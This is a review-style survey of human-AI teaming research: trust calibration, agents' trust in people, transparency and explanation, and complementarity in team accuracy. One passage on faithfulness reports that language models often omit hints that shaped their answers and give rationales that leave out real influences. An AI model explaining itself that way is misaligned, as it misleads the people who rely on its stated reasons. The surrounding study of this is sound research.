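This approach avoids treating every fall in trust as damage to repair. But sufficient trust can still be unwarranted, since a searcher whose trust in a poor robot is 0.95 has more than enough for any of these decisions. Teams therefore need evidence of the robot's reliability. They also need to detect changes in trust without interrupting the work. One possible sign is how closely a person and a robot move together, which correlated with changes in reported trust in a study of 22 people. Webb and Hunt present their framework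 as an outline and acknowledge that such signs need more evidence.

### When an agent has to rely on a person

The robot also depends on the searcher, for example to report what was inside a building. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) uses "artificial trust" for an agent's assessment of how far it can rely on a person. The assessment has to cover willingness as well as competence, because a searcher who can inspect a wall may decline if it would take too long. Willingness is hard to infer from behaviour, so Centeio Jorge suggests that agents ask about it directly. In one of the dissertation's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences only when the work was not critical, and in urgent work they cared most about efficiency.

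Centeio Jorge warns that an agent's misplaced distrust can harm people or reduce their autonomy. Such distrust can also be hard to correct. For example, a robot that underestimates a human searcher and takes over every inspection gets no evidence of how well the searcher would have done.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models in 324 simulated scenarios. Each scenario required three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help or take over. The rules specified every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

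Many of the errors involved too much checking. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One of these checks added 0.30 to the loss and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Getting more information about a partner is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does next, and if that change would reduce the expected loss by at least as much as the check adds.

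These models did respond to evidence. In 36 pairs of cases, Sonnet changed its choice exactly when it should have, but it picked the best action in both cases only 86% of the time. For example, after a partner's success, it bought a safeguard that was worthwhile only after a failure. The partners in these tests followed stated rules, whereas a robot working with a real searcher would also have to estimate the probabilities.

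### Delegation and advice in a quiz tournament

Letting an agent act unsupervised is different from accepting its advice, and few studies observe the same people doing both. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players doing both with 16 agents over 24 games. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the best current models.

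In the part of the game that tested delegation, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent, with 90% confidence, interrupted a clue about a man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka". The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

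Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the average score of eight of the nine teams. Together, the teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed, but 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of 20 such questions. A team that mutes an agent too early gets no further evidence about its interruptions, so it has little chance of discovering the mistake.

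The game also included questions that tested how people use advice. The human players first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two agents, with confidence scores and explanations. Muted agents still gave advice on these questions, so a team could distrust an agent's timing and still use its knowledge. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time.

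Teams seldom relied on the agents inappropriately. When they began with a correct answer, they abandoned it for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, but 64.5% when another agent agreed with their wrong answer. The confidence scores helped little, because when people and agents disagreed, using confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. People who saw explanations that cited particular clues abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

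With practice, teams also got better at telling which agent to believe when the two disagreed, choosing correctly 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% later. But the players were experts in a familiar game, and the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI, which may have made the agents' mistakes easier to anticipate. The players also got quick feedback on many questions, whereas a searcher who follows advice to stay out of a building may never learn whether the advice was right.

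### Trust and performance in a simulation

Kalluri simulated teams of five people and five robots working through a stream of tasks, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows three of the five scenarios, each averaged over 50 runs. Productivity is the number of tasks completed per 1,000 steps of work by a team member.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Task success | Productivity |
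|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% | 3.28 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% | 4.29 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% | 2.15 |

The teams with the lowest trust performed best, and those with the highest trust performed worst. But much of the gap in trust came from the starting values, which Kalluri set at 20 in one scenario and 70 in the other. The gap narrowed from 50 points to 35 during the simulation.

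Kalluri suggests that the low-trust teams worked well because transparency and frequent communication let people verify what the robots did. Those teams also had the most reliable robots, which is a simpler explanation. When Kalluri varied one factor at a time, reliability accounted for 93% of the variation in task success, and transparency and communication for no more than 3% each.

A simulation like this can show that low trust and good performance are compatible under a given set of rules, and which rules matter most, but not that people follow those rules. Only four of the eight influences on trust that Kalluri checked had about the same strength as in earlier experiments with people. The rise in trust from 70 to 73.2 is particularly doubtful, because these robots were only 40% reliable. In Guo and Yang's model, trust in such a robot would settle at 0.40 if people weighed successes and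 failures equally, and lower if they weighed failures more heavily.

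## Explanation and transparency during joint work

When a robot advises a searcher to wait, the searcher cannot tell from the advice alone whether the robot has detected something dangerous, puts more weight on safety than they do, or has made an error, such as misreading a wet wall. Experiments show that having the robot say more sometimes helps, but it can also slow people down or make them more confident in a mistake.

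### What an agent can reveal

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explanation, which means clarifying it. A robot that displays "chance of a threat: 45%" is transparent about its estimate. If it adds that a heat source behind the door raised the figure, it has explained the estimate. An agent that sends every sensor reading to a searcher who cannot interpret them discloses a lot but explains very little.

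Agents often explain a decision by naming the features of the situation that influenced it, or by stating how confident they are. They also give contrastive explanations, in which they explain why they chose one option over another, such as waiting instead of sending the robot in first.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the best-known framework for deciding what an agent should display. The framework is modelled on the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 covers the results it predicts and how uncertain they are.

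| Content | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| State | The robot has scanned two of four walls and proposes waiting | 1 |
| Goals | It gives safety a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3 | 1 |
| Reasons | A heat source behind the door raised its estimate | 2 |
| Expected outcomes | Going in carries a 30% chance of meeting a threat | 3 |
| Uncertainty | The wall is wet, so the true chance could be anywhere from 20% to 45% | 3 |

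A display doesn't need all three levels. Someone with only seconds to decide may do better with just the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency always to increase trust, since people who learn that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also warn that more information gives people more to read. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes later simulations in which transparency improved performance and trust but, under some conditions, also increased operators' workload and delayed their decisions.

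*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* updates the framework and argues that teammates need transparency in both directions, so the searcher should also keep the robot informed. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes an alternative that Lyons proposed in 2013, in which an agent also shows what it has inferred about the person. The robot might show that it has classed the searcher as tired, so that the searcher can correct it if it is wrong.

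### Explaining a reward function

An agent's goals need separate explanation because a person teaching an agent their priorities needs to know what it has learned so far. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes two ways to show this. The agent can display the considerations in its reward function and their weights, or demonstrate the behaviour that the reward function produces.

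Suppose the robot gives safety a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3. As before, meeting a threat without protection causes 10 units of harm and waiting takes 4 units of time. The searcher could read the weights on a screen, but would have to do some algebra to discover that the robot recommends waiting wherever the chance of a threat is above 0.17. The robot could make this easier to see by demonstrating that it would go in at a building where the chance is 0.1 and wait at one where it is 0.2.

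But the demonstration is only valid while the equipment stays where it is. If waiting takes 2 units of time instead of 4, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and the robot would wait at the building it had said it would enter. The weights have not changed, so a searcher who knew them could work out the new threshold. Sanneman and Shah expect weights to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones, where the considerations may be too many to list or have no plain names. They propose an experiment to test this but report no results.

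They also suggest four tests of whether a person has understood the agent's priorities. The person can describe the priorities in their own words, pick them from a list, choose the best of several courses of action, or demonstrate the best one. For the first two tests, the score is the number of items that appear in both the person's account and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the searcher correctly says that the robot considers harm and time, but wrongly says that time matters more. The two accounts contain four different items, which are harm, time and the two opposite rankings. They share only harm and time, so the score is 0.5.

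### The smallest correction that makes a plan make sense

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should explain only the differences between its model of the task and its teammate's that make its plan look wrong to the teammate. Explaining everything it knows about the task would mostly repeat what the teammate already knows. The paper calls this approach model reconciliation. A model describes the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action.

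One example is a Fetch robot, which has an arm and wheels and must carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its shortest plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know this expects three actions and sees the tuck as a wasted step.

The robot's model and the person's differ in three ways, and the algorithm searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the person's updated model. If every action costs the same, the single corrections have these effects:

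| Correction | Shortest plan the person would now expect | Robot's plan, as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | Has a wasted step |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Is the best plan |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Would fail, because the torso is still up |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | Has a wasted step |

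The robot therefore only has to say that moving requires a tucked arm. If no single correction had worked, the algorithm would have tried combinations.

This explanation is complete, but something the person learns later may undo it. If they learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step, and its plan will look impossible without one. The robot can prevent this by also explaining that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the robot's model and the person's can undo it. Monotonic explanations tend to be longer, so a designer has to decide how much to tell a teammate now to avoid confusion later.

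*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people in studies using maps of a planning problem understood such explanations and thought them necessary. But the method makes two strong assumptions, that the robot knows the person's model and that the person is as good at planning as the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because nobody wants to describe everything they believe about a task. Its system instead has a language model use the person's question and the robot's records to predict how the person's model differs from the robot's.

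The robot's model may also be the wrong one. If its map shows a staircase that has since collapsed, its explanation would replace the searcher's true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person dispute an explanation and update the robot's model instead. Reconciliation also cannot resolve a difference in priorities. A searcher who learns that the robot's weight on safety is 0.7 will see why it recommends waiting, but may still have good reason to go in.

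### The argument that explanation improves teamwork

The case for explaining during joint work usually depends on five premises:

1. The explanation reflects what actually drives the agent's behaviour.
2. The person can take it in while working.
3. It helps the person predict when the agent will be wrong.
4. The person acts on that prediction.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost in attention.

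If all five hold, the team should do better. Each can fail while the others hold, and a study that only measures whether people like the explanations tests none of them. Verhagen reports that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies use human participants to test whether explanations work.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the behaviour. Designers can guarantee this for some agents by displaying the rules that control them. They cannot guarantee it for language models, because a model can write a convincing rationale that leaves out what influenced its answer. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation without identifying its basis.

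Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. However, earlier work that *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews found reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training.

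Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

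gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers.

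However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The two kinds of test are compatible, since an explanation can leave out an important influence and still improve predictions on average. But an average improvement is less reassuring to someone working with an agent, who may have to decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

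The observers in that study were programs. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people also predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its explanations. The study's weaker AI judge improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without explanations.

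Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour in real conversations by editing the prompts. The model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had misled it. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI observer predict the effects of such edits. Training a model on the results of these experiments improved its predictions about its own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt it had not trained on.

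A teammate can sometimes run the same kind of check. If the robot attributes its estimate to a heat source, the searcher can cover the source and ask for another scan. If the estimate doesn't change, the heat source was probably not the reason.

### Taking in an explanation while working

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations during a shared task in Minecraft. A person and an agent worked on a house of 89 pieces. The agent could gather materials and make some parts, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote the agent's rules as small decision trees, so explanations that displayed these trees were faithful by design.

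In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. They saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the agent's current status, or the decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the agent's decisions, but only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what it would do. Neither helped them perceive the current situation, probably because they could already see the agent's view of the game.

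In the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues measured how long 30 people took to build the house with the agent. They classed 13 participants as novices and 17 as experts, based on how quickly each had built the house alone. Novices finished faster with the status phrases than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also showed what the agent had inferred about their actions.

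The explanation that taught observers the most did not help people who used it while building. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the tree overloaded novices, and that for experts the attention it required outweighed its benefit, perhaps because they already knew how a helpful partner would behave. Different people took part in the two experiments, so it is unclear whether those who understood the agent better also worked better with it. There were only 13 "novices", and all of them had at least 20 hours of experience with Minecraft.

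Participants of both kinds rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent that explained nothing, even though the tree did not speed anyone up. Such ratings therefore don't reliably show whether explanations improve a team's work.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations from an agent that had learned its behaviour. Each of 38 participants played four 80-second games of Overcooked. One part of the agent chose among 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another carried out the chosen subtask. Fourteen participants got no explanations, 14 saw the chosen subtasks as text, and 10 heard them as speech.

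People scored 125 on average without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 4.6 points per game without explanations and 9.3 with them, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. But if each group improved steadily, people with explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind, so they may just have been catching up after a worse start.

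The explanations most clearly affected how people felt about the agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who heard the explanations rated their bond with it at 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech makes an agent seem like a partner whose statements matter. This agent chose its subtask again at every step, so it could announce one subtask and then do another. One participant who read the text noticed this and began to watch the agent's actions instead of its explanations. Several others in the text group didn't notice the explanations until late in the experiment.

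That account is plausible, but the voice may have put people off, because it came from whatever speech software their browser used. The sample was also too small to detect a moderate effect on performance. Most participants were experienced gamers, who resemble the experts in the Minecraft study, so the result provides little evidence about people who are new to a task.

### Knowing when the agent is likely to be wrong

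A person who can predict what an agent will do may still be unable to predict when it will be wrong. For example, a human searcher may know that a robot always recommends waiting at brick buildings without knowing whether they are dangerous. An agent can address this by telling its teammates where it tends to fail.

In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and job. Four groups had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group also saw the AI's confidence in each answer. Another saw how often the AI had been right about similar individuals, a figure that came from a second program trained to recognise where the AI went wrong.

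| Help | Average correct (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| AI's answer | 31.6 |
| Answer, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 31.8 |
| Answer and confidence | 33.0 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar individuals | 32.6 |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without help. But Behzad and colleagues recruited the unaided group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to get help or not. Among the groups that had help, the added information led to about one more correct answer in 40.

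The AI was wrong about eight of the study's 40 individuals. For four of them, the figures were low, which was a fair warning, and for the other four they were misleadingly high. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answers, those who saw either figure were less likely to follow these wrong answers when the figure was low and more likely to follow them when it was high. Because people acted on the figures, disclosing a weakness helps only as far as the agent can detect it.

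Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar individuals calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ in how well they thought they understood the AI. A warning can apparently change a person's decision without improving their understanding of how the agent works.

### What to explain, when and to whom

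An explanation takes attention, so it is worth giving when it is likely to change what the person does. The earlier robot's sensors misread brick, so it recommends waiting when a searcher who weighs harm and time equally should go in. A warning that corrects the mistake saves 0.5, but each unit of time spent listening loses 0.5. If one building in five is brick and the robot explains itself at every building, the average saving is 0.1, so the explanation must take less than 0.2 units of time to be worthwhile. If the robot explains itself only at brick buildings, the explanation can take up to one unit.

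During joint work, an agent tends to help its teammate more by sharing its weak spots, its next action and any fact the teammate lacks than by fully explaining its reasoning. The novices in Minecraft did best with a short phrase, and a single correction was enough to explain the Fetch robot's plan. A full explanation is more useful before or after the work, when someone has time to study it. It also matters more when a person has to judge the agent's priorities or decide whether to give it more authority.

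The best moment for an explanation is just before the two teammates' actions affect each other. In Fernandes and Sardinha's pilot, the agent explained its choice at every step, and people could not keep up. They then limited explanations to occasions such as when the person was in the agent's way, when the agent was about to do something essential to the soup, or when it changed subtask, with at least six seconds between messages. Participants still wanted the agent to commit to a role for the next several seconds, which it could not do. An agent that might change its plan at the next step should say so, or not announce its intentions until it can stick to them.

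Explanations help newcomers most, because they cannot yet predict what the agent will do. An experienced teammate may be better off with a display that gives explanations only when something unusual happens. For example, a searcher who has worked with a robot for months needs reasons only when its recommendation departs from the usual pattern.

The explanation people need also depends on the decision. Verhagen found that people took on more moral responsibility in sensitive situations when agents explained the possible consequences. If the searcher has to choose which of two trapped people to reach first, explaining what each choice would probably mean for both of them is worth some delay, even if it doesn't change the choice.

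## Agreement, complementarity and team performance

A robot that only recommends what a searcher would have done anyway does not improve the searcher's work, even if the searcher trusts it, understands its reasons and shares its priorities. A team achieves complementarity when it performs better than its best member would alone.

### Beating the better member

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity by comparing losses on the same set of cases:

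L(team) < min(L(person), L(agent))

L measures error, such as the share of wrong answers. Chen and colleagues, who judge alignment by results over a whole interaction, write a similar condition for a single step of the work:

r*(x, h, a; τ) > max(r*(x, h, ∅; τ), r*(x, ∅, a; τ))

The symbol ∅ means that a member does nothing, so the step must yield more when both members act than when either acts alone. Augmentation is a weaker condition, which only requires the team to outperform the person alone.

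Suppose a searcher is right about whether a building is dangerous 70% of the time, and a robot is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right at 56% of buildings, only the searcher at 14%, only the robot at 24%, and neither at 6%. At least one of them is therefore right at 94% of buildings (1 − 0.3 × 0.2), which is the highest accuracy a team can reach by choosing between their answers.

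When the searcher and the robot disagree, as they do at 38% of buildings, a real team has to decide which to believe. If it tossed a coin each time, it would be right at 56 + 19 = 75% of buildings, which is worse than the robot alone. To beat the robot, the team must settle more than 24/38, or 63%, of the disagreements correctly.

The ceiling also depends on how much the robot's and the searcher's errors overlap. If the robot errs only where the searcher also errs, the ceiling is 80%. The two then disagree at 10% of buildings and the robot is right at all of them, so the searcher cannot improve on the robot's answers. If the robot always gives the searcher's answer, both are right 70% of the time and the robot adds nothing. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that, for teams that choose between answers by confidence, complementarity is impossible once the members'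 errors are too strongly correlated, and that nearly perfect members can achieve it only if their errors are almost uncorrelated.

A team can also reach a conclusion that neither member reached alone. Suppose 10% of buildings contain a threat, or odds of 1 to 9. The searcher hears a noise that multiplies the odds by 4, making them 4 to 9, or 31%. The robot detects heat, which also multiplies the original odds by 4, so it arrives at 31% too. With equal weights on safety and time, waiting is better when the probability of a threat is above 40%, so each would go in based on its own clue. But if the two clues are independent, together they make the odds 16 to 9, or 64%, and the pair should wait.

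### Why agreement and correction conflict

A searcher who is confident but wrong needs a robot that disagrees. But according to experiments cited in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026), people's trust in an AI depends heavily on how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. Always agreeing keeps the robot's influence but leaves the searcher's mistakes uncorrected. However, a robot that often contradicts a confident searcher may lose influence at the buildings where the searcher is unsure and needs its help.

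Correcting errors is difficult even when team members make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks that involved checking AI systems. People and models erred on different items often enough to leave considerable room for complementarity. But people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, and automatic methods of combining the judgements were, on average, only slightly more accurate than the better single source.

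Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* that where the AI was wrong, people reached the right verdict 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with assistance. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with the two assistants, because assisted people did better where the AI was right. Assistance therefore reduced the cases in which only the person was right, which are the only cases where someone choosing between their own answer and the AI's can improve on the AI.

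### Two models and a rule for choosing between them

Amin, Yin and Khanna try to get both trust and correction by using two models. They begin with a simple account of how people use advice. A person whose confidence is above some threshold ignores the AI. Below the threshold, the person follows the AI with probability r, which equals the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. The team's accuracy is then:

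c × P₁ + (1 − c) × [r × A + (1 − r) × P₂]

Here c is the share of cases in which the person is confident, P₁ and P₂ are the person's accuracy when confident and when unsure, and A is the AI's accuracy when the person is unsure.

Suppose the searcher is confident at half the buildings and is correct on 90% of those, but on only 50% of the others. If the robot always repeats the searcher's answer, the team's accuracy stays at 70%. A robot that is correct on 90% of the uncertain buildings, but agrees with the searcher on only half of those where the searcher is confident, raises the team's accuracy to 80%. If it could also agree with the searcher on all of those, the team would reach 90%.

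A single model usually cannot both agree with people and be accurate where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues prove that when these aims conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the uncertain cases by a larger amount. They therefore train an "aligned" model to reproduce people's answers, with more weight on cases where people are confident, and a "complementary" model to give correct answers, with more weight on cases where people are unsure.

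Ideally, the system would show the aligned model's answer whenever the person is confident. Because it cannot observe the person's confidence directly, it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. This rule comes close to the ideal if the models' confidence is well calibrated and the aligned model is more confident than the other model whenever the person is confident.

They tested the method on photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds, which people find harder to tell apart than the objects. They simulated the people in this test using 4,644 labels that real people gave in a pilot study. Alone, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

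| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both models, with the confidence rule | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 9% is relative. Team accuracy rose by six percentage points over the standard AI, and by about four over the single model trained for team accuracy. But by the formula above, the two-model system does not achieve complementarity, because it scores 82.6% without the person. The complementary model does, since its team scores nine points higher than the model alone and almost five higher than the person alone. The main comparison also includes no ordinary AI as accurate as the two-model system, so it is unclear how much of that system's gain comes from switching between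 agreement and correction.

The assumptions about human behaviour matter even more. One is that confident people never change their minds, so neither correcting nor endorsing a confident mistake has any effect. In the invented example, the searcher is confidently wrong at 5% of buildings, and the aligned model would learn to repeat those mistakes. Another assumption is that trust depends only on agreement, not on whether the AI turns out to be right. But the quiz players that Gor and colleagues observed got better with practice at telling which agent to believe. The experiment therefore shows what the method would gain if people behaved as assumed.

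### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. Every row of the table except the first compares the team with its better member.

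| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and better member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member alone. Relative to that member, teams did significantly better on creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, than on decision tasks, although the average gain on creation tasks could be due to chance. Gains were clearest when the person was the better member.

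Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and teams scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams scored 69%, which was lower than the AI alone. If their errors had been independent, the person or the AI would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so both tasks would have left room for complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

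They also suggest dividing the work so the AI does only the parts it is better at. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better member working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. Teams that divided the work did better on both comparisons, but they may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

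### Whether people had a chance to learn

These averages might be low because the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

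Explanations seemed to help only when people also got feedback. With both, the team tended to beat its better member (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations alone, it clearly did worse (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). This makes sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations accompany good advice.

The evidence is thin, however. The favourable figure comes from 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. It is also an open question whether the finding extends to language models, according to the Max Planck Institute's announcement of the paper's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (idw, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, 2026).

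Feedback also has to be informative. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. The searcher often has this problem after advice to wait.

### When the agent repeats what the person knows

In the earlier example, the noise and the heat were independent clues. Suppose instead that the robot's 31% comes from the same noise, picked up by its microphone. The right estimate is still 31%, and the pair should go in. A searcher who treats the robot's estimate as new evidence will reach 64% and wait. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

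Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of this problem at MIT. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and the trust β is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence. Someone who ignores the overlap completely adds up the evidence like this:

combined log-odds = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

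With β = 0.25, the searcher multiplies their own odds of 4 to 9 by 4^0.25, or 1.41, and gets a probability of 39%. They go in, which is right if the robot heard the same noise but wrong if it had independent evidence. Too little trust in the robot can therefore compensate for correlation neglect, but it also makes the searcher underuse new information.

Kong and colleagues prove that if a person ignores overlap completely, a weak AI lowers accuracy when λ is greater than 1 − β/2. For example, suppose a searcher who relies on three equally good, independent clues is right 70% of the time. If the robot has one of those clues and the searcher gives its evidence full weight, the searcher's accuracy falls to about 69%. If the robot had all three clues, accuracy would stay at 70%, because every clue would count twice.

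Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 cases from ChatBench, an existing dataset in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from one of two 2024 language models and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight they should have. The university's announcement of the paper, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), opens with a different problem, in which people do not realise that an AI is telling them what they already know.

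At that level of trust, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but how much of the overlap people noticed remains unclear. The harm from double-counting is therefore mostly a prediction of the model, and the main measured problem was that people trusted a good AI too little.

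GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, compared with 85.1% for people who used it. When people disagreed with it, they followed it about 70% of the time. In a simulation, a rule that followed it 92% of the time raised the team's score to 87.7%. With Llama, people scored about the same as the model alone, and a similar rule scored 1.4 points lower than they did. Kong and colleagues think people did better than the rule because they could read and judge Llama's reasoning, while the rule used only the person's stated confidence and the model's average accuracy on each question.

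### When the agent is far better

A person's second opinion becomes harder to use well as the agent improves. The table assumes that the searcher's accuracy stays at 70% and that the searcher's errors are independent of the agent's.

| Robot's accuracy | Ceiling | Only the searcher is right | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to beat the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 14% | More than 63% |
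| 90% | 97% | 7% | More than 79% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7% | More than 97.7% |

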